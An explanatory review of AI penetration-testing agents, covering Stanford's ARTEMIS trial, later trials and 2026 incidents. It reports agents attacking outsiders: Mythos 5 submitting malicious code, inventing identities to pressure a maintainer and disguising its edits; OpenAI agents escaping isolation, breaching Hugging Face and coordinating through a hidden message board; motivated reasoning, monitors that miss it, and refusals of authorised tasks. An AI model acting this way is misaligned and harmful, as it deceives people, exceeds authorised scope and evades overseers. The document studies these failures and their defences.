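The scope covered only the 12 subnets and excluded everything else, including the rest of the university, its suppliers and its cloud providers. The rules also prohibited anything that could stop a service, lock accounts, destroy data or deceive staff. The agents received similar limits in their instructions. If an attack would disrupt the network, they were to report the weakness without triggering it.

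Lin and colleagues call the agents unreliable and open to manipulation by what they read on the network, so written limits were not enough. A member of the research team also watched each agent's session live. These monitors were computer science students with experience in networking and security, trained by the university's IT department. Meanwhile, a member of the IT staff watched the network's logs for trouble.

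The monitors could stop an agent by ending its process, shutting down the machine it ran on, or cutting that machine's connection. These controls were independent in case one failed. The monitors never needed them for a breach of the rules, since no person or agent left the scope or did anything the researchers classed as unsafe.

Reports went to the research group, which checked them and worked with IT staff to fix the confirmed vulnerabilities. The report form had fields for steps to reproduce the finding and for anything left behind that needed cleaning up. The university had fixed every vulnerability before the paper appeared.

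This preparation resembles what the NCSC requires of a testing firm, though with closer supervision. The agents chose their own targets and actions within the scope, but people were ready to intervene throughout, so the trial was autonomous only in a narrow sense.

### How ARTEMIS works

ARTEMIS has a supervisor, a changing group of sub-agents and a triage module. Before the supervisor starts, the software turns the assignment into a long to-do list, which helps the supervisor stay on task for hours. The supervisor then hands out tasks to sub-agents, reads their logs, sends them follow-up instructions and ends the ones it no longer needs.

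The sub-agents are modified copies of OpenAI's Codex. A separate module writes instructions for each one, including advice on suitable tools and a reminder of the limits. As many as eight sub-agents worked at once, and the average was just under three.

The triage module first checks whether a proposed finding is plausible, in scope and new, then tries to reproduce it. If either step fails, the module sends the supervisor the reason. A finding that passes both gets a severity rating and a written report. XBOW's validators do a similar job for web flaws, but ARTEMIS has to handle many more kinds of system, and its triage relies on a language model's judgement.

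Agents often declare a job finished too early. When the ARTEMIS supervisor does this, the software summarises the work so far, clears the supervisor's context and starts a new session.

The researchers ran two versions of ARTEMIS. One used GPT-5 throughout. The other used Claude Sonnet 4 for the sub-agents and rotated the supervisor role among five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, in the hope that different models would suggest different things to try.

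### How the researchers scored the findings

Each valid finding earned points for severity and for technical complexity. The severity points were eight for a critical vulnerability, five for high, three for medium, two for low, and one for an informational finding.

Complexity depended on how hard the weakness was to detect (*D*) and to exploit (*E*), each rated from 1 to 10. A participant who exploited the weakness received *D* + *E*, while one who only confirmed that it existed received *D* − 0.2*E*. For example, a critical flaw with *D* = 2 and *E* = 8 was worth 18 points in total if exploited and 8.4 if only confirmed.

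The scoring rule rewards skill, as the researchers intended, but a client might rank the same reports differently. Clients usually want to hear first about weaknesses that are easy to exploit, and the rule gives these fewer points. It also deducts no points for false findings, although somebody has to spend time ruling them out.

### Results

| Place | Participant | Valid findings | Share of submissions valid | Severity | Complexity | Total |
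|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tester | 13 | 100% | 44 | 67.4 | 111.4 |
| 2 | ARTEMIS, several models | 9 | 82% | 54 | 41.2 | 95.2 |
| 3 | Tester | 8 | 100% | 45 | 45.0 | 90.0 |
| 4 | Tester | 13 | 100% | 64 | 21.8 | 85.8 |
| 7 | ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 6 | 55% | 29 | 24.2 | 53.2 |
| 11 | Codex, GPT-5 | 4 | 57% | 26 | 12.6 | 38.6 |
| 14 | CyAgent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 4 | 57% | 13 | 10.6 | 23.6 |
| 15 | CyAgent, GPT-5 | 4 | 80% | 12 | 7.4 | 19.4 |

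The other seven testers filled the remaining places. CyAgent is a simpler research scaffold with a single agent.

ARTEMIS's second place is less certain than the results table suggests. The paper lists six critical vulnerabilities, two high, four medium and one low for the tester in fourth place. These are worth 72 severity points, but the table gives 64. With the other eight points, this tester would have scored 93.8, 1.4 behind ARTEMIS. ARTEMIS ranks second or third by each of total score, severity, complexity and number of valid findings, so the claim that it worked at the level of the stronger testers is still sound.

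Three more agents found nothing. Two of them, Claude Code and the web-testing system MAPTA, refused the task. ARTEMIS used the same models without a refusal, so these two results reflect how the safeguards responded to each agent's scaffold and instructions rather than the agents' skill.

Incalmo had done well in its designers' own test networks, but on Stanford's network it stalled during early reconnaissance and found no vulnerabilities. Lin and colleagues blame the stall on its rigid set of tasks. Stanford's network was also much larger and more varied than those test networks.

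The scaffold mattered on this network. With GPT-5, ARTEMIS scored 53.2, Codex 38.6 and CyAgent 19.4. On Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag challenges, ARTEMIS with GPT-5 solved 48.6% and CyAgent 45.9%, a difference the researchers attributed to chance. Testing only on such challenges would therefore have missed most of the advantage ARTEMIS showed on the live network.

Part of ARTEMIS's advantage came from running longer. Codex stopped after 17 minutes, according to Jones, and both versions of CyAgent finished in under two hours. A simple loop that prompted Codex to continue might have narrowed the gap, but the researchers did not try one.

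### Where ARTEMIS did better than people

ARTEMIS could follow several leads at once. When a scan turned up something interesting, the supervisor sent a sub-agent to investigate and carried on. The tester who came third noted that a directory server was worth a second look but never went back to it. ARTEMIS and other testers reported the server as vulnerable.

It also kept working for longer. Jones reports that only ARTEMIS was still submitting valid findings after eight and a half hours.

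ARTEMIS worked from the command line and could not operate a browser's graphical interface, but this limitation helped it in one case. Six of the ten testers found a weakness in a server with a modern web page for administrators. An older server had the same weakness, but its encryption was so outdated that current browsers would not load the page, and the testers gave up. Both versions of ARTEMIS found the weakness on the older server.

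The paper also credits agents with systematic enumeration, meaning that they work steadily through a long list of machines, but this did not give ARTEMIS thorough coverage. The ten testers together found 49 different vulnerabilities, most of which appeared in only one or two testers' reports. The best tester found 13 and ARTEMIS found nine, so ARTEMIS and every individual tester missed most of the vulnerabilities. A client would have learned far more from several testers, or from a tester and an agent, than from the best participant alone.

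### Where it did worse

Eight of the ten testers found a critical weakness that gave them control of a Windows machine through a remote screen in the browser. ARTEMIS could not work with the screen, so it looked up known problems with the product, reported some minor misconfigurations and moved on.

ARTEMIS also submitted false findings more often than the human testers. In one case it reported that a default password had worked because the server returned the code for a successful request, but the server had only sent it back to the login page. A person looking at the page would have seen this at once. Two of the testers' 71 submissions were invalid, compared with two of 11 from the better version of ARTEMIS. The GPT-5 version had five invalid findings, one of which was a duplicate, even though the triage module had tried to reproduce every finding from both versions.

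Stronger testers tended to use a weakness to get further into the network. ARTEMIS usually reported it straight away and looked for another, so it sometimes moved on from a machine without finding its most serious problem.

To test whether ARTEMIS had missed vulnerabilities because it lacked the skill or because it overlooked them, the researchers chose four that people had found and it had not. They gave the GPT-5 version hints at five levels of detail, with up to two hours for each attempt. It found each vulnerability at least once. It succeeded in seven of 12 attempts with the three most detailed levels of hints, and in one of eight with the two vaguest.

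Lin and colleagues conclude that ARTEMIS had much more trouble recognising weaknesses than exploiting them. The trials suggest this, but they included only one attempt per combination, and five of the 12 attempts with good hints still failed. PentestGPT's agents had similar trouble recognising what to do next.

### Eighteen dollars an hour

The cost of ARTEMIS received a lot of attention. Security Boulevard's *For $18 an Hour Stanford's AI Agent Bested Most Human Pen Testers* (2025) is typical, but its headline combines the cost of one version with the performance of another. The GPT-5 version cost $18.21 an hour and came seventh, beating five of the ten testers, one of them by 0.2 points. The version that came second cost $59 an hour.

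The figure of $60 an hour for a human tester comes from an average US salary of $125,034 a year, which understates what a client pays. The researchers paid $2,000 for about ten hours of testing, or $200 an hour. The better, more expensive version of ARTEMIS cost almost as much per hour as the salary-based figure, but less than a third of what the researchers paid.

Both comparisons are incomplete because the figures for ARTEMIS cover only model fees. They leave out the student who watched each session, the IT employee who watched the logs and the people who checked the reports. One supervisor paid the tester's $60 an hour would double the cost of the better version and more than quadruple that of the cheaper one. An organisation could save this money by letting the agent run unwatched, but the Stanford researchers were not prepared to do that on a live network.

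### How much one trial can show

The researchers acknowledge that ten testers are too few for statistical tests. Each version of ARTEMIS also had only one scored run. *From Controlled to the Wild* (Conde, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for evaluating testing agents that includes repeated runs, because the same agent can produce different findings each time. A second run at Stanford could easily have moved ARTEMIS a few places up or down in the ranking.

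The winning tester had done a good deal of reconnaissance from outside the network before the timed test began, which may explain some of the gap to second place. ARTEMIS may also have had an advantage if its scored runs used the second version of the scaffold, which the researchers designed after studying how the third-placed tester had worked on this network.

Ten hours is short for a penetration test, which usually lasts one or two weeks. The time limit probably favoured ARTEMIS, since it can examine many machines while a person is still reading scan results. With two weeks, people would have had more time to return to leads and combine weaknesses, which the better ones were already doing. ARTEMIS might also have kept finding weaknesses, and the trial doesn't show which effect is larger.

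The university's IT staff knew about the test and manually approved actions that security systems had flagged and that would normally have been blocked. This is reasonable in an authorised test, but the results therefore cannot show whether a real intruder using ARTEMIS would have got as far.

A university network is unusually open. Many of the serious findings were basic lapses, such as default passwords and shared folders that anyone could read. A company with fewer such lapses would be harder to attack, and one that relies on Active Directory would be a different kind of target.

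### What newer models have changed

ARTEMIS used models from 2025, and the models that took over Zero Energy in late 2026 are far stronger. Nobody appears to have published a rerun of the Stanford trial with the newer models, so their effect on the ranking hasn't been measured directly. Of the agents' weaknesses, difficulty with graphical interfaces has probably shrunk most. XBOW's agents, for instance, now log in to websites and browse them like ordinary users.

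A controlled experiment from November 2026, *Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues), gives a more cautious picture. The researchers recruited 40 people and paired them by experience. One person in each pair worked with Claude Code, running DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, and the other worked without any language model. Everyone had eight hours on identical copies of a test network, and the severity points were the same as at Stanford.

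People with the model reported more valid findings on more machines than people without it, and more of them reached the internal network. They also tested systems outside the agreed scope far more often, and the highest individual scorer worked without a model. When the researchers ran the same agent by itself, it never gained a foothold on an internal machine. They ran it alone only once, with a model chosen partly because it rarely refused, so the result is weak evidence about the best agents of late 2026. It more strongly supports the claim that a person can get much more out of an agent than the agent achieves alone.

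### Trials on organisations' own systems in 2026

The strongest later trial on an organisation's own systems comes from AISI, which tested its research platform with several models. *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes the two-week exercise, which produced the five-step cloud attack mentioned earlier. The models worked on a staging copy, a separate duplicate of the live platform with the same defences but no real users or data. Using a copy removed most of the danger that the Stanford group had to manage with live monitors. However, the exercise had no comparison group of people working without AI, so it can't be used to judge whether the models did better than testers would have.

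AISI compared three ways of using the models. In the first, a coding agent reviewed the platform's source code. In the second, an autonomous agent started with an ordinary researcher's access and tried to reach data it was not allowed to see. In the third, a security researcher steered the agent and approved each action before it ran.

The code review took the least effort to set up and produced the most reports of serious flaws. It then took the most staff time, because many of the reported flaws were harmless or already dealt with elsewhere, and only AISI's most experienced engineers could tell which. The other two methods took longer to prepare but gave clearer results, and both found the five-step attack.

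Unlike the one at Stanford, this exercise also tested whether the defences would notice. A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity, but a more advanced one detected some of it, including repeated attempts to obtain login credentials.

Aikido's *Autonomous vs. Manual Pentesting Benchmark* compares autonomous and human testing on four live web applications. It reports that the autonomous tests took hours instead of weeks and found critical logic flaws that manual testers had missed. Aikido sells the autonomous tests, so its report is weak evidence without independent confirmation.

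The British government has also tried models on the public source code of its own services. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* reports 407 findings from nine organisations in a month, for £13,000 in model fees. That is about £32 per finding, but some of the weaknesses were already known and under control, and the figure excludes the cost of the specialists who checked the findings. The agents produced possible findings much faster than people could verify them. When expert checking takes up most of the time, a low price per hour or per finding is a poor guide to the cost of a test.

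## Tests that went beyond their authorised targets

No agent left the agreed scope during the Stanford trial, but in other tests in 2026, agents attacked a software project and a company unrelated to the tests. That year, a security startup and Anthropic also disputed whether the startup's agents had permission to enter Anthropic's systems.

Three separate failures can lead to an attack on an unauthorised target. The agent may misjudge its scope. The test environment may not be isolated, so the agent's mistakes reach real systems. The people involved may also disagree about what was permitted, so an agent can do exactly what its operators want and still attack a system without authorisation.

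### AISI's test of July 2026

UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models, in which the institute was comparing a new cyber range with an older one. The institute gave the agents internet access so they could download tools, and ran them with the developers' safeguards switched off. It did not tell the agents to leave people on the internet alone, because it had not been clear that models needed such an instruction.

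An agent acted against real people or organisations in ten runs, nine of the 43 with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and one of the 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project. It then invented several online identities to press the maintainer, who decides what goes into the project, to accept the code. When someone questioned the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code.

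The behaviour began on 25 July. AISI's security staff noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and stopped all the runs within an hour. The institute found no resulting harm, but said that several attempts came close to succeeding and only people's vigilance had stopped them. It worked with GitHub, the platform that hosts the project, to remove what the agents had left behind.

The agents used a connection that AISI had given them, so no model escaped from its test environment. This case therefore mainly shows an agent misjudging the scope of its task, although AISI made that easier. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the challenge without going beyond its task. The prompt only partly explains the attacks, because agents also attacked outsiders in runs with correct instructions.

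### Replaying the attack

Mythos 5 called the people it targeted "personas", so it may have thought the maintainer was a character in the exercise. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation on behalf of AISI by replaying the incident with a simulator that had no internet access and made up the responses of every outside system.

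The researchers stopped the agent's conversation just before it submitted the malicious code and condensed it into a summary, as the agent's software does in long runs. They corrected wording that described real people as simulated, then added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test and that the agent was on the real internet. They let the model continue 25 times at each of nine levels, from no added statements to all 16.

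While working on the task, Mythos 5 continued the attack every time, even with all 16 statements (preparing an attack counted as continuing). But when the researchers asked it directly, about four statements were enough for it to correctly classify the attack as harmful and out of scope more often than not.

The researchers then added a section telling the model not to attack. It still attacked in three of 25 runs, which they find concerning, as a client would. But the prohibition had by far the largest effect on the model's behaviour, since facts about the target had changed nothing. A tester would normally put such an order in the agent's original instructions, where it might work better or worse than in a summary.

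The model's arguments were also poor. The project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, and Mythos 5 often concluded from this that the maintainer was an AI agent, although many human programmers use such assistants. Järviniemi and colleagues found 15 kinds of invalid argument in the tested models' answers, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have allowed the attack to continue. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded models for finishing tasks, but they had no access to the training data that could confirm it.

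To find out whether the incident was a one-off, the researchers gave eight models 100 simulated security challenges with a clearly stated target. They counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to somebody outside the scope:

| Model | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
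| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |

The later Claude models did much better than Mythos 5, but they were much more likely to suspect that the challenge was a test of their conduct. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell whether the newer models are better at respecting limits or at recognising such tests.

The scores of the OpenAI models are also hard to interpret. GPT-6 Astra, one of the two models that solved Zero Energy, correctly stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were made up, so it might behave differently on a real network. GPT-5.5 never delivered an attack, but the main reason it gave for stopping was practical obstacles, so it might go further where an attack is easier.

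Anthropic's public position hardened between August and October. Its first statement, quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), was about how to evaluate capable agents safely. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". AISI is sharing the records with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models.

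### The Hugging Face incident

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. On 16 July 2026, it announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of its infrastructure. The company did not know who was behind the attack. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models had carried out the attack during an internal test.

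OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The test was ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model must exploit a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards, and the test environment had no direct internet access. The models got onto the internet anyway, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers, and broke into its systems to look for them.

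The agents reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials that Hugging Face's services used. The company found no tampering with its public models and datasets. In July it was still assessing whether the attack had affected any customer or partner data. OpenAI later reported that agents had also copied some private test data into a public dataset.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the agents' persistence partly to the test. Before the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model. OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately, but they found a way to leave one another messages, and 93% of the tasks they discussed were among those 198. Most agents already had the hidden string, but they kept going because they had read that the scoring also required proof that they had used the intended method. OpenAI's version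 of the scoring did not check for this proof, so the attack on Hugging Face gained them nothing.

This case was primarily a failure of isolation, because the agents were never meant to reach an outside system, but their judgement also failed. One agent noted that Hugging Face was potentially outside the intended scope and that the attack was arguably unauthorised. Another hesitated to run code there, then went ahead after a fellow agent wrote "GO" on the shared message board. "Misjudging the scope" understates the failure, because these agents recognised the problem and then ignored it. Other agents in the same test refused to take part. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) also describes a coordinated attack that lasted several days.

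In both incidents, the agents were stuck. AISI's faulty prompts made the challenge look impossible within its limits, and some ExploitGym tasks may have had no known solution. A penetration test for a well-defended client could put an agent under the same pressure, because the systems in scope may have no way in. OpenAI is now expanding training that rewards a model for reporting that a task is broken or impossible, or for stopping safely.

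An internal team at OpenAI saw warning signs in late May, when it observed an agent using the message board and some forbidden internet access. The leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not know what these signs meant. OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face's announcement.

Hugging Face closed the weaknesses, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. When it tried to analyse the attack records with commercial models, they refused because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company instead ran GLM-5.2, a model anyone can download, on its own machines.

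OpenAI restricted access to the research model and paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on its latest models intended for release. It also tightened the isolation of its test environments. It now requires automated monitoring of the model's written reasoning in all evaluations that give tools to models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is false, they must pause the activity.

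### Environments connected by mistake

Isolation can also fail without any effort by the agent. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. One outside partner had built all four tests. Claude's instructions stated that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had given it access.

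Claude's behaviour was more excusable here than in AISI's test, because the evaluators had given it false information. Even so, according to Järviniemi and colleagues, Anthropic found that Mythos 5's reasoning was biased towards treating its targets as simulated.

Such incidents can easily go unnoticed. Anthropic scanned about 141,000 test records and found three incidents. The fourth happened in January 2026, but Anthropic discovered it only in August, in records that the first scan had missed. The company then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

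### The Cathedral dispute

In October 2026 researchers at Cathedral, a security startup, said their AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages. eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026) gives both sides' accounts. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but no model weights, source code or conversations. It said Cathedral had overstated the risk and broken its bug-bounty rules. Cathedral said it had followed research standards.

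Both statements about the rules could be true. A bug-bounty programme gives outsiders advance permission to test a company's systems, as long as they keep to the company's terms. Research standards are customs among researchers, and following them does not entitle anyone to enter a company's systems. Cathedral's reply therefore doesn't settle Anthropic's complaint. But Anthropic and Cathedral both have an interest in how people see the intrusion, and deciding between them would require comparing the programme's terms with a full record of what the agents did.

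The agents got in through another company's software, which may also raise the question of whose permission Cathedral needed. Stanford avoided that problem by excluding its suppliers from the scope.

The dispute in this case is over what Cathedral was permitted to do, so neither an agent with better judgement nor a better-isolated test environment would have resolved it. XBOW's removal from a programme that did not allow automatic scanners was a milder form of the same problem. In a commissioned test, the scoping meeting should settle such questions.

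### Misleading text on a target

An agent can also go wrong because of what it reads during a test. It has to read web pages, files, error messages and program output to find weaknesses, and anyone who controls the target can write that text. Rahul Dev T Y and Nath (2026), in *Toward Secure AI-Powered Penetration Testing Agents*, point out that most protections for language models were designed for chatbots and assume trusted input, a short exchange, human supervision and output that is only text. A testing agent breaks all four assumptions, and its output can become a command within seconds.

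Agents can have difficulty staying within their authorised targets because the operator's instructions and the contents of a target's files both reach the model as text, and the model has to infer which text has authority. If a file on the target falsely states that the client has extended the scope, an agent might act on this claim and move on to a system that nobody has approved, whereas a human tester would ring the client.

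An agent's design affects how far the damage from a false statement in the target's text spreads. In a single-agent system, the same model reads the text and chooses the next action, so the statement can affect that action directly. An agent with lasting memory may store the statement and act on it much later, when the source is no longer in its context. In a multi-agent system, one agent can pass the statement to others, which may give it more weight because it comes from another agent.

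Rahul Dev T Y and Nath argue from the designs of existing systems, so their survey shows that agents are exposed to such deception but not how often it would work. The 2026 incidents offer some indirect evidence. At OpenAI, the agent that saw "GO" treated a message from another agent as authorisation. In AISI's test, one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used. Mythos 5 also tried to plant instructions where other people's AI coding tools might read them. No target deliberately misled its tester in these cases, but in two of them agents acted on text from a source with no authority over the test.

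Summaries can cause a similar problem without an attacker. The summary in the AISI incident described real people as simulated, and an agent that resumes from its own notes has little reason to check them. Stored findings help agents through long attacks, as PentestGPT v2 showed, but they also preserve mistakes.

### How well the proposed protections work

Some experimental evidence suggests that clear instructions help. AISI tested a prohibition directly in its replays. OpenAI also built a test to measure how often models attack the infrastructure around them while working on ExploitGym. The rate can fall more than a hundredfold when a model runs with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software. OpenAI does not give the underlying rates, so a client could not work out how often runs would still go wrong.

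Software that blocks actions outside the scope does not depend on the model's judgement. It should therefore still work if the model's reasoning leads it to attack an unauthorised target, provided that someone has entered the scope correctly and the agent cannot bypass the software. NeuroSploit's guardrails blocked such actions on a practice network, but Dos Santos did not test them on a live one.

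Results on monitoring are mixed. OpenAI checked its current monitoring system against the records of the Hugging Face incident and found that it would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. This probably overstates the system's ability, because OpenAI had used the incident to improve its detection of such behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues report that Anthropic's monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's conduct in one of Anthropic's own incidents, because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look legitimate. Checking network connections against a list of permitted targets would avoid that weakness.

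Isolation has the weakest record relative to how much everyone relies on it. OpenAI had tested its environment before the incident, but the agents still got out. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) argues that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. In August, AISI was tightening network controls on its ranges and adding live monitoring and checks that each task has a solution. OpenAI said it was investing in automated attacks on its own barriers. Neither organisation's August account includes results from such tests.

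There is even less evidence about protection from misleading text. OpenAI is building training tasks that teach models to distrust unauthorised instructions, but gave no results for them in August. Until someone measures this protection on systems that try to deceive the agent, it is safer to control the scope outside the model, because an agent misled by text on a target still cannot edit the list of authorised targets.

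The targets' checks worked better than the testers' own controls. Hugging Face's AI-assisted alerts detected the intruders before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible. The maintainer in the AISI case read the proposed code and rejected it.

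## What remains manual: evidence from working testers and from reviews

Most of the tests described so far measured what agents achieve by themselves. In November 2026, Yu and colleagues instead studied how language models change the work of human testers. Their survey and trial, together with recent reviews, show which parts of a penetration test people still do. People do some of these parts because current models are unreliable at them. They would keep doing others even if the models were much better, because somebody has to give permission and take responsibility for the result.

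### A survey of 167 practitioners

The researchers advertised their survey in online security communities, asked testers to pass it on, and received 167 valid responses. Respondents had a median of three years of hands-on experience, but 64 did not work in security-related jobs.

Of the 167 respondents, 159 had used language models for penetration testing in the previous year. The share is probably lower among testers in general, since people who use the models have more reason to answer such a survey. About 96% of the responses came from internet addresses in mainland China, where the available models and the rules on using them may differ from those elsewhere.

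More than half of the 159 users worked mainly with a general-purpose coding agent such as Claude Code. Another 21% preferred an agent built for penetration testing, and only 9% relied mainly on a chatbot.

The survey divided a test into six activities: gathering information, choosing which weaknesses to attack, carrying out the attacks, extending an attack from a captured machine, verifying the results, and reporting. About half of the respondents used models in more than a quarter of cases for all six. They used them much more widely than they trusted them to work alone:

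| Activity | Use models in more than a quarter of cases | Think a model can do it alone or with limited checking |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing which weaknesses to attack | 92.9% | 44.2% |
| Extending an attack | 81.9% | 38.4% |
| Verifying results | 79.5% | 36.8% |

The last column records opinions, and respondents used models of very different strength. But their habits are consistent with those opinions. About 87% of users said they still had to intervene, most of them at key decisions, and three quarters substantially checked a model's output before acting on it.

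### What holds testers back

When asked what kept them from using models more, 47.8% of users named resource and service limits, such as cost, usage quotas and slow responses. Unreliable results were named by 36.5%, and restrictions on sharing a client's data by 33.3%. Cheaper models could ease the most common complaint, since it is partly about cost and capacity.

Users could also name up to two problems they often met. The most common, at 39.6%, was poor handling of complex environments and state, which means keeping track of logins, sessions and network routes across several machines. Deviation from the scope or safety limits came to 27.0%, but that average hides a large difference between ways of working:

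| How tester and model divide the work | Users | Poor handling of environments and state | Deviation from scope or safety limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model helps with small pieces | 18 | 38.9% | 5.6% |
| Tester hands over single tasks | 27 | 59.3% | 25.9% |
| Tester and model decide together | 54 | 46.3% | 16.7% |
| Tester sets the goal, model plans and acts | 60 | 25.0% | 43.3% |

The rise in the last column is unsurprising, because an agent that picks its own targets has more chances to pick a wrong one. The fall in the other column is harder to interpret. Respondents had only two choices, so those who named scope had one left for everything else. Testers may also give an agent a whole goal mainly when the network is simple.

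Yu and colleagues then asked respondents to imagine a model that could complete all the technical work by itself, and 85% would still keep people involved. Their main reason was control of risk and safety limits, ahead of checking the results. One respondent had slowed full automation because it was too dangerous, especially where a client's business has to keep running.

Buyers may share this caution. Muncaster (2026), in *Trust in Automated AI Vulnerability Scanning Collapses to 9%*, reports that the proportion of organisations relying on AI automation alone for testing fell by 20 percentage points. The figures come from Cobalt, a company that sells penetration tests, so they need independent confirmation.

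### How people steered the agent

In the trial with 40 testers, all 20 people with access to the agent began by giving it the whole task. They then intervened 1,131 times in total, or about once every eight or nine minutes per person. In nearly half of these interventions, they told the agent what to do next, and in about a fifth, they restricted or stopped it. Testers intervened most often while extending an attack from a captured machine.

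One way the testers helped was by deciding when to give up. When one agent reported that it had run out of options, its tester told it to search more widely, and it went on to reach the internal network. Another tester accepted a similar report and stopped.

People added more to the depth of the test than to the number of findings. In its one run without human help, the agent made 22 valid findings, compared with an average of 15.3 for testers who used it and 5.6 for those who didn't. But none of the agent's findings concerned an internal machine, while 13 of the 20 testers who used it, and only three of those who didn't, had at least one such finding.

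Human involvement did not keep the tests within scope. Fifteen of the 20 assisted testers went outside it at least once, with 505 out-of-scope actions between them, compared with two of the others, who had eight. Four people accounted for 87% of the 505. In one case the agent proposed attacking a network outside the scope, and the tester chose that option. The agent treated the choice as authorisation and continued even after it detected that the network was not on the original list.

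### More findings to check

All 20 assisted testers used the model to prepare their reports, so report writing is already partly automated. The reports contained errors that a client would care about. One described a suspected weakness in a password-reset function as a successful account takeover. Another attributed stolen credentials to the wrong machine. Agents also left out results from earlier in the day until a tester prompted for them.

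Experts checked every reported finding and rejected 25.5% of those from assisted testers. The averages in the paper imply a rejection rate of about 19% for unassisted testers, so the model made reports only somewhat less reliable. The volume of findings was a larger burden on the experts, who had to check 411 from the assisted group and 139 from the unassisted group. The evidence for a single finding was often scattered across several files.

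Model fees came to about 5% of what the researchers paid the participants, so the agent's extra findings were cheap. But the researchers did not include the cost of the experts' time, which could offset much of the saving.

### Losing track between stages

Five researchers at California State University, San Bernardino, reviewed 111 experimental studies from 2025 and 2026 and found the same trouble with state. Their review, which Markovic summarises, divides an attack into seven stages: reconnaissance, asset discovery, vulnerability discovery, "exploit intelligence", privilege escalation (gaining higher permissions), lateral movement and persistence (keeping access over time). Two more layers apply to all seven stages, one for decisions and cooperation between agents and one for evaluating defences. Nobody has yet tested this framework as a working system.

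According to the review, agents can handle separate stages but lose information between them. They act on outdated facts or attach a password to the wrong account or machine. They accept plausible-looking output as proof that an action worked, then pass the mistake on to other agents. The reviewers attribute most failures of lateral movement to outdated information about the network. They cite Incalmo, which keeps this information in a database outside the model, as a system that did much better.

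The reviewers cite a 31% success rate from the benchmark PentestEval to show how far success on single stages falls short of a whole attack, but that figure is hard to interpret without context.

### Where the 31% comes from

For *PentestEval*, Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) built 12 vulnerable systems, nearly all web applications, from reports of real attacks. Experts worked out the correct result for each stage of a penetration test. The researchers then tested nine models on one stage at a time, giving them the correct results of the previous stage.

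| Stage | Average score (maximum 1) |
|---|---|
| Collecting possible weaknesses | 0.29 |
| Ruling out those that do not apply | 0.55 |
| Choosing what to attack next | 0.25 |
| Writing an exploit that works | 0.26 |
| Repairing faulty exploit code | 0.60 |

These scores are not directly comparable because each stage has its own measure. The score for choosing what to attack multiplies agreement with the experts on the overall order of priorities by agreement on the top choices, so a model with 0.5 on both would get 0.25. Still, ranking the weaknesses by their published severity scored 0.245, so the average model chose no better than this fixed rule.

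To test complete attacks, Yang and colleagues ran every language-model system on GPT-4o, three times per target. PentestGPT succeeded in 39% of runs when experts carried out its instructions and in 31% when an agent replaced them, a difference of about three runs out of 36. A simple program that went through the stages in a fixed order also succeeded in 31% of runs. Two autonomous systems, VulnBot and PentestAgent, succeeded in 6% and 3%.

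The researchers then replaced some of the fixed program's intermediate results with the experts' answers. A correct list of weaknesses raised its success rate from 31% to 50%. Adding correct filtering raised it to 53%, and adding correct choices of what to attack raised it to 67%. The list of weaknesses made a larger difference than the choice of what to attack (19 percentage points against 14), although Yang and colleagues emphasise the latter as a bottleneck. In the remaining third of runs, the program had the right target but could not produce a successful attack.

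### Three linked problems

In a July 2026 survey of 81 papers, He and colleagues identify three open problems that make one another worse: unreliable evaluation, weak performance on multi-stage attacks, and scarce training data.

PentestAgent's scores vary widely between evaluations. It scored 74.2% on its developers' own set of 67 targets, 21% on AutoPenBench (a benchmark that several groups share), and 3% in PentestEval. All three figures may be correct, but a buyer who saw only one would learn little about the system. Buyers also cannot compare research systems with commercial products, because none of the 81 papers tested a dedicated commercial platform on a shared benchmark.

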